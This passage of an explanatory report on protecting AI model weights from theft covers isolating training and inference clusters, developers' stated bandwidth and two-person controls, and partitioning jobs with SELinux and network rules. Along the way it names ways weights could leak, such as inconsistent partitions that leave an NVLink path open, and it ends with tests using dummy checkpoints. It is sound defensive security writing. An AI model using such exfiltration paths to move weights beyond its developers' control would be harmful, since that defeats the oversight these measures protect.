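It also doesn't protect small secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone can pass on some valuable research ideas in a brief conversation. An encryption key for a stolen checkpoint would also be small enough to send over almost any connection.

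Training across several sites would be difficult under the draft. Each enclave must be in one building, and no network may connect enclaves directly. For larger transfers, staff would have to carry encrypted drives between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could exchange gradients this way once a day for some kinds of training, but they call the idea speculative and say that training across sites may be infeasible.

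Inference may be easier to isolate. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes level 5 sites divided into strictly separate parts, with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. According to the report, developers could build these sites now with proven technology. The sites would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, not for general use.

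### What developers say they do

In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed among its security measures limits on outbound bandwidth and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. It expected the bandwidth limits eventually to become low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed.

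These measures were meant for a lower level of threat than RAND's level 5. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the policy behind them. The policy covers criminal groups, corporate spies and basic risks from employees, but excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. An insider who can run a training job is a particularly difficult case for the controls in this example.

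Controls on the cluster also don't protect copies kept elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that AI companies' researchers sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops. The speaker expected companies to increasingly keep weights inside data centres.

### Separate clusters or finer rules?

A developer could give each level of sensitivity its own cluster, with its own accelerators, storage and management hosts. The training and evaluation jobs would then share no InfiniBand, RoCE or NVLink connection, and a mistake in the SELinux policy couldn't create one. An intruder with root access to machine A still couldn't reach machine B. The administrator would protect a few exits instead of every connection between thousands of machines.

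The main drawback is less flexibility. If a sensitive cluster had 10,000 GPUs and a quarter were idle, other teams couldn't borrow the 2,500 spare ones. Moving a server to a less sensitive cluster would mean clearing its drives and GPU memory and checking its firmware. Researchers would also need separate copies of datasets and tools.

Isolation is more practical for training than for inference. Jain and colleagues note that weights in training stay in a small number of tightly managed clusters, while finished models often run on many machines owned by other companies. Each new site adds another copy of the weights to protect and another outbound path to restrict.

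Finer rules let jobs of different sensitivity share a cluster. They also restrict jobs within an isolated cluster. For example, a program that prepares training data may not need the weights, so a developer could put it in a separate partition and deny it access to checkpoints. An intruder who took over that program would still have to break into another job to get the weights.

The administrator would then have to keep rules consistent across SELinux, the switches, the DPUs, the storage system and the job scheduler. If eval_t couldn't join the training job's InfiniBand partition but could open the same NVLink channel, it could still receive the weights. Even simple separation can go wrong, as Nanos and colleagues found on two cloud providers' InfiniBand networks. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the huge volume of traffic inside training clusters makes dividing the network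 or inspecting its traffic less useful.

For the most valuable weights, the developer should probably start with a separate cluster and a strict limit on data leaving it, then add partitions between the jobs inside. For less sensitive models, partitions on a shared cluster may be enough if the switches enforce them and customers or researchers can't change them.

Either arrangement needs testing. RAND recommended running software that repeatedly tries to contact an outside address from inside the protected area. A developer could also create a dummy checkpoint labelled weights_t and have a test job try to pass it to eval_t over InfiniBand, RoCE, NVLink and shared storage.
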